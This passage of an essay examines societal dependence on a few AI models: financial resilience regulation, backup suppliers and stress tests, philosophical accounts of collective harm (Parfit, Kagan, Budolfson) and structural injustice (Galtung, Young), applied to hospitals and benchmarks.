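Even a thorough assessment of a model may not cover what happens if the model becomes unavailable. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) compares two kinds of rules. Rules for trustworthy AI, such as the EU AI Act, deal with whether a system is accurate, fair and safe enough to rely on. Rules for operational resilience are based on the premise that any system may fail, and deal with whether the service can continue. A bank could satisfy all the rules for trustworthy AI with a model it has no way to replace.

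Financial regulators can apply resilience rules to AI by requiring each bank to prepare for the loss of a supplier and by supervising the supplier directly. In the UK, the Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published joint rules for such companies in November 2024. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has a similar system for companies that provide technology to financial firms.

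Designation is very different from a safety threshold because it depends on how important a supplier is to the whole sector. A developer could come under these rules if enough banks depended on its model, even if the model had modest abilities. A very dangerous model that no bank used would not bring its developer under them.

So far the regimes cover AI developers only indirectly. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 companies as critical. The list included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which sell access to many AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Shelby reports that in July 2026 commentators still only expected the UK Treasury's designations to include major AI and cloud companies. Supervisors can therefore more easily examine the European data centres that run a bank's model than the company that decides when to change or withdraw the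 model.

Direct supervision of developers would help with some causes of failure. A supervisor could require OpenAI to test changes on clusters of realistic size, or to give banks several months' notice before it retires a model. But a supervisor could not have stopped the US government from suspending Fable. No one has proposed a regime for hospitals or schools that is as well developed as the one for banks, so protection is most detailed in the sectors that regulators already watched closely.

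People in finance prefer different remedies. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, asked participants at an October 2025 workshop to choose two measures to strengthen resilience against risks from AI suppliers. Fifty-two per cent chose legislation for AI service providers, 44 per cent chose common testing and certification, and 27 per cent chose moving models to alternative suppliers. Common tests would improve the average quality of models, but they could also increase dependency if most banks then chose the highest-scoring certified model.

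### Stress tests and plans for a substitute

A bank's plan for losing its AI supplier can fail if every other bank has the same plan. Suppose supplier A handles 60 per cent of the industry's AI requests, B handles 25 per cent and C handles 15 per cent, and every customer of A has a signed agreement to switch to B if A fails. B would then have to handle 85 per cent of all requests, 3.4 times its normal load. An assessor who checked each agreement separately could approve them all and miss the combined load on B.

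A sector-wide stress test can find this kind of problem. The supervisor asks every bank what it would do if A were unavailable for, say, three days. It then adds up the answers, tells the banks how overloaded B would be, and asks again. The Bank of England has already run multi-round tests in which financial firms learned of each other's actions and responded. It also runs stress tests of cyber and operational disruption. Breeden thinks authorities should now treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely, and improve the tests accordingly.

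Supervisors designing such a test need to decide how much disruption is acceptable. UK financial firms must already set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the longest or most severe disruption the service can bear. A bank might decide, for instance, that its fraud checks can't stop for more than two hours. If switching to another model would take three days, the bank must either switch faster or keep enough trained staff to do the checks without AI.

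Time limits work badly when a model keeps answering but gets worse. Shelby calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a lending model whose decisions become less accurate as a bank attracts a new kind of customer. The model answers every application on time, so ordinary monitoring detects no problem. Similar degradation can occur when a developer changes the underlying model. Shelby suggests that firms define in advance how inaccurate a model must become to count as having failed.

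An individual assessment can detect a decline that an uptime monitor would miss if the assessor runs the same test cases every week. If the assessor also knew that 50 banks used the same model, it could warn all of them after finding the problem once.

### When does a second supplier help?

The two hospitals at the start could avoid their dilemma if each had access to both models. If they normally used A and could switch immediately to B, each would lack a working model only 0.02 per cent of the time, and both would lack one at the same time just as rarely. Each hospital would have to pay for a second contract and train staff to use both models. A large hospital can probably afford this, but a small clinic may not be able to. A supplier with many captive customers also has little reason to make switching cheap.

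The calculation also relies on A and B failing independently. Suppose both models run on the same cloud service, which is down 0.5 per cent of the time. Each hospital's downtime is then at least 0.5 per cent, 25 times the earlier figure, however many models it buys from that cloud. When three cloud providers serve most of an industry, as in the Cambridge survey, models from different developers may often share a provider.

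A second model gives even less protection against wrong answers. The hospital knows to switch models during an outage, but nothing alerts it to a missed tumour. Asking both models about every scan would help only when they disagree, and language models often make the same mistakes. A hospital that wants a useful backup should look for a model with a different owner, cloud service and training data, perhaps from a different country. It can easily find out the owner and country and can ask about the cloud service, but developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to show whether two models are likely to miss the same tumour.

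## Is a deployment at fault if it makes almost no difference on its own?

If 600 hospitals already use the same AI model, an assessor reviewing its adoption by one more could truthfully report that this adds very little to the damage a national outage would do. Assessors could report the same about each of the other 600 hospitals, and the country would still be badly exposed to an outage.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, uses the term "collective harm cases" for situations in which things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, but no single act makes a difference to the outcome. According to the "inefficacy argument", the outcome therefore gives no individual a reason to act differently. Philosophers have mostly debated this with examples about pollution, voting and meat, but it also matters for assessing AI deployments one at a time. If the argument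 is sound, an assessor needs to ask only what each deployment adds.

### The bandits and the torturers

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) examined excuses such as "if I don't do it, someone else will". He thought people who judge decisions by their consequences would find this one very hard to answer, even though in some cases most of us would not take it seriously.

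Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells Glover's best-known example. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral qualms, but they notice that every plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover replied with what he called the Principle of Divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm. A bandit who takes a hundred single beans is therefore as bad as one who takes a whole lunch.

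In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a harsher case with the same pattern. A thousand torturers each used to have one victim, and each turned a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

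Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they used to. He argues that people who deny this make a mistake in moral mathematics by assuming that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. In a simpler case he gives, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither gunman did wrong. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

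In cases like the torturers', Parfit applies this principle only if each person knows the facts and believes that enough others will act in the same way. A hospital that doesn't know how many others have bought the same model therefore isn't in the torturers' position, though it would be closer if a regulator published the total.

Parfit also limits responsibility to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include anyone. For example, the victim of the shooting would have lived if both gunmen and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, even though Astaire had nothing to do with it.

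Parfit asks whether we should blame each torturer for the many tiny pains he adds or for joining the group. He tests this with a torturer who works alone. The victims are already in natural pain, about as bad as 500 turns of the switch would cause, and the torturer gives each of them one more turn. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to base his argument on what groups do together, which both sides can accept.

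### Why an equal share gives bad advice

One way to include collective harm in an individual assessment is to assign each deployment a share of it. Gesang's *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* discusses such a formula for climate change, (d/e) × h, where d is one agent's emissions, e is everyone's emissions and h is the total harm. If the same formula were applied to dependency on an AI model, a hospital that accounts for 0.2 per cent of the model's use would be responsible for 0.2 per cent of the damage from an outage, or £100,000 if the outage cost £50 million.

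Parfit gives two examples in which judging an act by the person's share of the total benefit leads to the wrong decision. In the first, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Four volunteers are already available. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she joins, her share is 100 divided by five, or 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the four would have saved the miners without her, so by joining she saves no one and the ten other people die.

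In the other example, only four people are available, and all four are needed to save the miners. One of them could save 50 people elsewhere. His share of the miners is only 25, so under the formula he should leave, and the 100 miners die.

The second mistake could easily happen in an AI market. Suppose a small developer will close unless one more hospital signs a contract. The hospital's decision determines whether the market keeps a second supplier, so the whole value of keeping one depends on that decision. The mistake would be to divide that value among all the developer's customers and conclude that the hospital's share is too small to justify its extra cost.

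Shares are still a reasonable way to divide costs. If hospitals decide to pay for a common backup system, charging each according to its use seems fair. But a hospital can't predict from its share what would happen if it chose differently.

### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. He thinks we can condemn the individual act without appealing to groups or shares, because a person who seems to make no difference usually has a small chance of making a big one.

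His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but every 25th sale triggers another crate. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering. If that outweighs the pleasure of eating a chicken, the customer shouldn't buy one.

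Kagan then corrects the example. The day's total matters, not a customer's place in the queue, because if the 25th customer had stayed at home, the next one would have triggered the order. If the butcher sells exactly 25, any of the 25 customers could have prevented the order by staying at home. If he sells 67, no single customer could have changed the order, since 66 sales would also have led to two crates.

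The same reasoning applies to AI suppliers. Suppose that 1,000 organisations are each choosing a supplier, and that a harm of size 1,000 occurs if at least 600 choose the same one. A buyer who chooses that supplier makes the difference only if exactly 599 of the other 999 also choose it. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm from the buyer's choice is 1. The buyer should choose that supplier only if its other advantages over the alternative are worth more than 1.

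Parfit had already warned against ignoring such small chances. He cited an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. That chance may justify voting when the result affects 200 million people.

The torturers seem to be a counterexample, because no turn of the switch has even a small chance of causing noticeable pain. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If someone asked the victim "Are you in pain?" after each turn, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end, so at least one turn must change the answer, and therefore how the victim feels. His argument is harder to dispute for AI dependency than for pain, because a backup service either has room for another hospital's requests or doesn't.

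### What happens when the system has slack?

Kagan's calculation depends on treating every total as equally likely. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that we often know some totals are more likely than others. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Someone who knows this and buys one T-shirt can be practically certain that the purchase won't affect how many he prints.

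Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers. For example, wholesalers can sell surplus meat for dog food, so a small drop in demand may never affect how much farms produce. If the buffers are large enough, the chance of making a difference can fall much faster than the size of the difference grows.

The example with 1,000 buyers shows how much this matters. The harm and the limit of 600 are the same in every row of the table, and only the buyer's expectation about the others changes.

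| What the buyer expects of the other 999 | Chance that exactly 599 choose the supplier | Expected harm from choosing it too |
|---|---|---|
| Every total is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Each has a 50% chance of choosing it | about 1 in 18 billion | almost 0 |
| Each has a 55% chance of choosing it | about 1 in 5,800 | 0.17 |
| Each has a 60% chance of choosing it | about 1 in 39 | 26 |

The last three rows assume that buyers decide independently. Real buyers copy one another, which would make the total harder to predict and the results less extreme. Even so, the same purchase can be almost harmless in one market and much worse than an equal share of the harm in another. (If exactly 600 buyers split the harm equally, each would answer for about 1.7.)

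Brian Hedden, the philosopher who defended monoculture with Manish Raghavan, thinks Budolfson overstates the importance of buffers. He argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them, so a buyer is less likely to cross one but does more harm by crossing it. Small changes in profit can also affect whether people invest in an industry years later. Unlike the customer in the T-shirt example, shoppers have little idea where the thresholds are or how close total demand is to them, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts know.

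Budolfson's objection would still hold if somebody had deliberately kept the thresholds far from normal demand. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. His reply is weaker for AI, because a few cloud companies supply most of the computing power and can plan their spare capacity. If a company keeps enough idle servers for 100 extra hospitals, adding one very probably won't overload them.

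Other harms from dependency have no threshold. If an outage at one hospital does one unit of harm, and the harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, as the cost of bank failures can in Beale and colleagues' model, an outage at 600 hospitals does 360,000 units. A 601st hospital adds 1,201 units, about twice an equal share of the total. That is only a third of one per cent of the total, so the hospital seems to make almost no difference. But an assessor who examined it alone would count only one unit.

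### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks people can have a reason to act even when their act won't change the outcome. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who supports Hillary Clinton. The voter may see her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory without believing it will decide the election, and Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right.

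Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Suppose a country needs about 400 of its hospitals to choose something other than the most popular model, and it is unclear whether enough will. A hospital that chooses another model is then helping, even if the final number turns out to be 380 or 450. Once 400 hospitals have signed long contracts with other suppliers, the next one can no longer help by doing the same.

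An assessor could use this test without calculating anyone's chance of changing the outcome. But in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's solution. If the outcome will be the same whatever one hospital does, it is hard to see how its help would benefit its patients or anyone else.

This argument is also hard to apply in practice. Suppose the less popular model misses one more tumour in every thousand scans. Before accepting those extra misses, the hospital needs to know how much good its help would do, and it can't work that out just from the fact that the outcome is still open. An assessor who tried to put a number on it would probably have to estimate how likely the hospital's choice is to matter, which is Kagan's calculation again.

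### Is nobody at fault?

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, argues that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is a Sunday afternoon joyride in a sport utility vehicle. According to lecture notes from the University of Colorado, he admits the drive feels wrong and looks for a principle that would justify the feeling. An obvious candidate is that an act is wrong if it harms others.

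*Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, a 2016 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains why one person's emissions may not meet this condition. On a common view of responsibility, an act causes a harm only if it is both necessary and sufficient for it. A flood 35 years from now would happen without one person's joyride, and the joyride alone wouldn't produce it.

This test clears too many people. Neither of Parfit's gunmen fired a necessary shot, since the other would have killed the victim anyway. A lit match isn't sufficient for a fire, because a fire also needs fuel and oxygen, but we still blame the arsonist. The test would also clear both an AI developer and a careless customer if each contributed something essential to an accident.

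Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is also less permissive than it first seems. According to the College of Charleston's *It's Not My Fault*, a set of notes on the chapter, he denies only that an individual driver who wastes fuel breaks an obligation. He accepts that it is morally better not to waste fuel and that we may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving. He also thinks governments have an obligation to act and that people should press them to.

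Mark Carney took a similar view of the Fable suspension, calling for diversification without blaming anyone. Iris Marion Young's account of responsibility also separates a duty to change the rules from blame for following them.

### Adding a number, judging the set or changing the rules

Kagan's approach would add to each deployment's assessment the harm that the deployment might trigger, multiplied by the chance of triggering it. To estimate this, an assessor has to know roughly how many other organisations use the model and how many would be too many. The figure should go up as the market nears that number and down as it moves away. It would be most useful for large purchases, such as a contract covering 150 of a country's 1,000 hospitals, which is much more likely to trigger the harm than a contract for one clinic.

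A tiny individual effect would not show that the collective harm is tiny. If 700 hospitals already use a model and the danger begins at 600, each hospital can correctly say that its leaving would change nothing if the others stayed. Kagan accepts this consequence of his view. He imagines a shopper who has reliable proof that one more purchase won't affect the butcher's order. Setting aside any influence on other shoppers, he sees no consequentialist objection to buying the chicken.

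Parfit's approach works better here because it starts with all 700 hospitals. The assessor first asks whether they are together creating an unacceptable risk, and only then whether a particular hospital belongs to the group. But it is difficult to decide what each hospital should do, because just over 100 need to switch and the assessment doesn't identify which ones. Parfit admits that there can be more than one smallest group, as when five people stand on the miners' platform and any four would be enough. Kagan adds that a duty of the group may not pass to each member, and may conflict with duties members already have. Here, it could conflict with a hospital's duty to give its own patients the most accurate diagnosis it can.

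A rule for all the hospitals can settle which of them switch. Parfit describes two political solutions to problems of this kind: make the harmful choice impossible, or make the better one in each person's interest. A health ministry could limit any one model to fewer than 600 hospitals, or charge for using the most popular one. A charge of £20,000 a year would persuade only the hospitals that can switch for less than that. If too few switched, the ministry could raise the charge. This would probably be better than asking an assessor to decide which hospital has the weakest excuse.

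Getting such a rule adopted can be a collective problem too. Each hospital benefits from the rule whether or not it helps campaign for it, so each may leave the work to others. Parfit thinks this second problem is fairly small in well-organised democracies, where it may be enough for people to understand the original problem and vote, but much larger between countries with no common government.

### Large developers are not small contributors

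All these puzzles concern people who are each responsible for a tiny part of the harm. Hospitals choosing a model are in that position, as is a small firm that builds an app for 200 customers on the most popular model, but a leading developer is not. In the example with 1,000 buyers, one buyer has a small chance of pushing the supplier past the limit of 600, while the supplier can stay below it by turning customers away. It could also reduce the harm by keeping spare capacity or making it easy for customers to move to a rival.

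Kagan begins his paper with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream and kills a girl who drinks from it. The case is easy because she would have lived if the owner had acted differently. A developer whose single faulty update cuts off 600 hospitals is much closer to this factory owner than to a harmless torturer. That doesn't mean the developer was wrong to win so many customers, but the developer can't defend a careless update by pointing out that each hospital is a small part of the market.

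Large developers can still argue that if they don't release a dangerous model, someone else will. Glover examined this excuse, and developers who judge a release by its marginal risk often rely on a version of it. Suppose two developers each publish an open model that gives attackers everything they need for the same attack. Neither release makes a difference given the other. But like the two gunmen, neither developer can use the other's release as an excuse if each expected the other's release.

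The answer may change if one developer releases its model only because the other already has. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y, who knows this, can save someone else's life, but doing so will unavoidably kill the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should save that person. Y would not have killed the man if X hadn't poisoned him, so X alone is responsible for the death.

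By the same reasoning, a second developer may be blameless if its model does a lot of good, adds no danger to what attackers can already do, and would have stayed private without the first release. If the developer would have published the model anyway, it shares the responsibility. An assessor can't tell which is true by testing either model, and would need to see what the second developer was planning before the first release.

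## Do structural accounts of harm call for a different kind of assessment?

Glover's bandits and Parfit's torturers know what they are doing to their victims, but many people contribute to harm without having a victim in mind or breaking any rule. Some philosophers and social scientists therefore look for harm in social arrangements, such as markets, laws and habits, before examining individual conduct. An assessor who took this approach would still need to test AI models, but also to judge the arrangements in which people use them.

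### Harm as a gap between what is and what could be

The peace researcher Johan Galtung gave an early and influential structural account of harm in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). He thought it too narrow to define violence as injury or killing by someone who intends it. He proposed that violence is present whenever something influences people so that their physical and mental lives fall short of what they could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because the world has the medical resources to prevent it, whereas a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century would be hard to call violence because it may have been unavoidable. Galtung called such harm "structural violence" when it has no clearly identifiable actor behind it.

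Oddly, under Galtung's definition, a new technology can create violence without making anyone worse off. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with a certain cancer survive, and nothing could save the rest. An AI model then makes it possible to save 80 per cent, but the hospitals that treat half the patients can't afford it. Overall survival rises to 70 per cent, but there is now violence where there was none before, because 10 per cent of the patients die avoidably.

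An assessor who tested only the model would find the improvement but miss the people who go without it. Still, it would be perverse to block the release because some people go without. Galtung's definition identifies a gap that somebody should try to close, but it doesn't specify who should close it or how much it would be worth spending.

"Violence" may also be the wrong word. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticised Galtung's broad use of it in 2008, but *Structural Violence* argues that a careful reading of Galtung answers each criticism. Comparing what happens with what could happen is useful whichever word we choose.

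### Sandy's search for a home

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young looked more closely at who is responsible for such harm. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. Sandy has to leave her run-down apartment building in the city because a developer has bought it to convert it into condominiums. She hopes to live closer to the mall, because she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus.

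The few apartments near the mall are too expensive, and most of the suburban ones she can afford are on the other side of the city, so she uses her savings as a down payment on a car. She also applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment a 45-minute drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord, like most landlords, requires a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

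Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice with social causes, though Young accepts that some readers will disagree. Nobody in this story wrongs Sandy, and an agent at the apartment-finding service even goes out of his way to help her. Sandy isn't at fault either, since she has a steady job and looks after her children well. Young also denies that Sandy's situation is simply bad luck, like being struck by lightning, since a city that leaves housing mostly to the market will predictably have too few decent homes that people like Sandy can afford.

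Young calls the way we usually assign responsibility for a harm the liability model. We ask whose action caused the harm, and whether they acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. (Strict liability drops the requirement of fault but still needs a cause.) Sandy's old landlord, an obvious candidate, was not obliged by law or custom to find new homes for the tenants after selling the building. Well-paid professionals who want to live in the city centre made the conversion profitable, but none of them can trace Sandy's troubles to their own choice of home.

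The liability model also treats harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state of affairs, but in Sandy's city the normal state of affairs is the problem. Assessors who judge AI releases by marginal risk can make the same mistake. If small clinics are already vulnerable to one supplier's decisions, a new model that leaves them equally vulnerable adds no marginal risk and passes.

### Responsibility without blame

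*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as a situation in which institutions and people's actions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain the power to dominate or have access to abundant resources.

Her alternative to the liability model is the "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to the process that produces an injustice shares a responsibility to help change it. They share this responsibility even if they aren't to blame, and finding one person guilty doesn't clear the others. The aim is to change what happens next, which people can do only by acting together.

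Young's main example in the 2005 paper is sweatshops. The owner of a small clothing factory may truthfully say that competitors would undercut the factory if it paid its workers more. The retailer that sells the clothes may have little contact with the factory. J.C. Penney alone bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Young notes that campaigners rarely ask for a particular factory to close, because two more would probably open elsewhere. Refusing one AI release can be just as ineffective if a rival is ready to supply the same customers.

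Young developed the model further in *Responsibility for Justice*, a book published in 2011, after her death. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what we can ask of people depends on four things. The first is their power to influence the process. The second is privilege, because people who benefit from an arrangement can usually adapt to a change without serious hardship. The third is their interest in change, which is often strongest among the victims. The fourth is collective ability, meaning how easily they can organise with others.

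The table applies these four grounds to a country where most hospitals depend on one AI model.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets prices, notice periods and how easily hospitals can switch | Earns money from customers who can't easily leave | Wants to keep them, but also to avoid a disastrous outage | Can agree on common technical formats with rivals, within antitrust law |
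| Cloud provider | Decides how much spare capacity to keep and who gets it | Is paid whichever of its hosted models hospitals use | Gains little from idle servers | Can plan with other cloud companies for emergencies |
| Hospital | Can train staff to work without the model, but has little influence on the market | Gets a good model without paying for a backup | Has patients who would suffer in an outage | Can negotiate jointly with other hospitals |
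| Regulator | Can impose the same rule on everyone | Gains little directly | Should protect patients, but may fear driving away investment | Can work with foreign regulators |

An assessment of the model might not mention the cloud provider, which may have the most control over whether a backup would work. The hospitals' bargaining position also depends heavily on whether they act together. The developer risks losing only one of its 600 hospital customers if it refuses a single hospital's request for a guaranteed backup, but half of them if 300 ask together. Young expected that the most powerful participants would often have the least interest in change, so weaker ones would have to pressure them.

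Young's requirement that people contribute to the injustice may be too strict, because being able to help at little cost may matter as much as having taken part. Suppose a university has a suitable backup model that it could share cheaply, but has never bought or sold anything in this market. It seems to have a reason to help the hospitals even though it did nothing to make them dependent.

### What tests for fairness leave out

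Much of the work on algorithmic fairness compares how a system treats different groups, for example whether it makes more mistakes about Black people than about white people. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), which concerns AI in education, reports that sociologists and scholars of science and technology criticize this approach for concentrating on models and datasets and neglecting the institutions and history behind an injustice. A test that compares two racial groups as if they were interchangeable categories also leaves out the hierarchy between them.

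*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes a social structure as a network of causes and effects, in which a chain of events can produce injustice even when nobody is to blame for any step. It considers changing how strongly one event in the chain leads to the next. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rates 100 of 1,000 defendants as likely to reoffend. If a court jails everyone with that rating, 100 people go to prison by mistake, and many may lose their jobs and homes. If the court instead offers them help finding work, the same 100 mistakes do little damage. The algorithm's error rate doesn't show how the court uses the rating.

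An assessor of a single deployment could at least ask the court how it uses the ratings, but some effects appear only when many systems follow the same rule. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) suggests that students examine how a rule for one self-driving vehicle could have unforeseen results across a whole system and entrench an injustice. For instance, one car that takes a side street to avoid a traffic jam bothers almost nobody, but 10,000 cars following the same rule could fill the streets of a poor district where few people own a car.

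The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued in *Nature* in 2020 that we should ask how AI shifts power, instead of whether it is good or fair. A facial recognition system might be equally accurate for every race and still give the police more control over people they already watch closely. An accuracy test would not detect that shift in power.

Her question is worth asking before a deployment, but the answer doesn't settle whether to go ahead. A chatbot that helps tenants challenge illegal evictions also shifts power, and most people would welcome that. We also need a view about which shifts are unjust. By Young's definition, a shift is unjust if it puts large groups under a threat of domination or deprives them of opportunities to develop their abilities.

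### Small harms that add up

Philosophers also disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has to be a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" view, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative view, smaller harms that people normally classify as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

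Suppose a society can repair ten units of damage to its institutions each year, and AI causes eleven. The extra unit would look unimportant in any annual review, but after 50 years, 50 units would remain unrepaired. An assessor of one deployment would see only a small part of one year's eleven units. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably leave out such damage, because it tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm.

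The example assumes that the society never gets better at repairs. People often respond to growing damage by spending more to fix it, and then the harms may not accumulate at all. Kasirzadeh's distinction gives a reason to track the total harm, but finding out whether today's harms are accumulating would require measuring how fast institutions recover as well as how often AI harms them.

### When the tests are part of the problem

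Assessments can themselves contribute to structural injustice. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. A high score brings a developer prestige, trust and customers, so researchers concentrate on what popular benchmarks measure. A few elite institutions and well-funded companies create most of the influential benchmarks, and rich laboratories can best afford to compete on them.

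Young identified five "faces of oppression", and Branford and Kraft argue that four of them are present here: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. Marginalisation is the easiest to see. Researchers who work on languages with little training data may get hardly any attention for excellent work, because the best-known benchmarks mostly test English. This can happen even if no one treats these researchers badly and everyone else just follows the normal practice of the field.

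Some of the conduct Branford and Kraft describe is worse than normal practice. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI and Epoch AI kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company had "fudged" the results for Llama 4 a little by using different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft condemn this conduct but think removing a few bad actors would not solve the wider problem.

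Their best evidence about the tests is a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had no definition of what they measured or used a disputed one, and almost half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. This is a good reason to be cautious about the scores, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and exclude outsiders, because even a badly defined test can often separate better models from worse ones.

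The criticism also applies to safety assessments that depend on similar tests. If a regulator required only tests in English, a developer could pass all of them without learning whether its safeguards worked in Swahili. Correcting this would require reconsidering who chooses the tests and whose problems they cover, because assessing more models in the same way would leave the same gap.

### A safe monopoly

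Structural risk and structural injustice both direct attention away from the individual system, but they don't always lead to the same judgement. People in AI governance mostly use the idea of structural risk to explain how incentives make a disaster more likely. Structural injustice concerns who has power over whom and who bears the burdens, even if no disaster happens.

Suppose one company supplies all the AI models in a country. It has no rival to race against, and government inspectors work in its offices and can stop any release. With one developer instead of ten, there are also fewer companies that could make a catastrophic mistake. As long as the inspectors do their job, someone concerned about competitive pressure and catastrophe should probably welcome this arrangement.

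The company then raises its prices, and rural clinics can no longer afford its best model. The company also stops supporting a minority language because few customers use it. Every employer screens applicants with the company's software, so a person it wrongly rejects has no other system to try. The company breaks no law, and it passes every inspection because the inspectors look for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Young would have good reason to call this structural injustice, since large groups lose opportunities while the company's owners grow rich.

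Low prices would not entirely remove the problem, because Young's definition includes the threat of domination, and customers with no alternative have to rely on the company's continued goodwill. But a regulator could remove much of the injustice without bringing back competition if it limited prices, required the company to serve everyone and gave rejected applicants a way to appeal. Many countries regulate their water companies in a similar way.

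The monopoly itself could count as a structural risk, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolistic markets as a possible effect of AI. But if the monopoly makes catastrophe less likely, its critics need another reason to object to it, and Young gives one. Her account is less useful when two equally powerful countries race to build dangerous AI, because the danger could be enormous even if neither country dominates the other and their citizens share the danger equally.

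### Does Young let wrongdoers off?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, objected to separating responsibility from blame so sharply. She argued that if people have a responsibility to change an unjust arrangement and do nothing, we should eventually blame them, because otherwise they can ignore their responsibility forever without being guilty of anything.

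*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes the related objection that Young's model plays down Americans' guilt, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. It does praise the model for directing Americans towards dismantling the military system that contributes to unjust wars.

Young had a practical reason for not assigning blame. She thought that people who feel accused look for excuses or accuse somebody else when they need to be cooperating. This claim about psychology is plausible, but it may not hold for companies. A cloud provider that can safely ignore an appeal to shared responsibility might respond quickly to the threat of a lawsuit.

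Young still saw a place for liability. She wrote that factory managers who break labour laws deserve punishment and that landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame. In the later version of Sandy's story, Sandy also faces some discrimination because she is a single mother. A landlord who discriminates against her is at fault, but punishing him would not create more affordable homes. The two kinds of responsibility deal with different parts of her problem.

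This answers the charge that Young excuses ordinary wrongdoing, but it doesn't fully answer Nussbaum's concern about people who fail to take up their shared responsibility. A distinction by the philosopher Maeve McKeown, which Branford and Kraft use, addresses much of that concern. In "pure" structural injustice, nobody intends the harm and everyone acts acceptably. The injustice is "avoidable" if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and "deliberate" if they keep it going for their own gain. McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible for changing the structure in the last two cases. Branford and Kraft classify the injustices of AI benchmarking as avoidable, because large technology companies benefit from the system and could change it but don't.

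An injustice could move from one category to another as people learn about it. Suppose a regulator tells a cloud provider that 600 hospitals would have no working model if its service failed, and that a backup would cost very little. The provider may have done nothing wrong until then. If it has still not acted three years later and has no good excuse, it deserves blame for the next outage. If a developer's careless update causes that outage, the developer is also liable for the update.

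### Can anyone test a structural claim?

Structural explanations of harm can fit almost any result, and one that does is no use to an assessor. For example, a critic can say that a dominant AI company is exploiting its customers if it raises prices, or trapping new customers if it lowers them.

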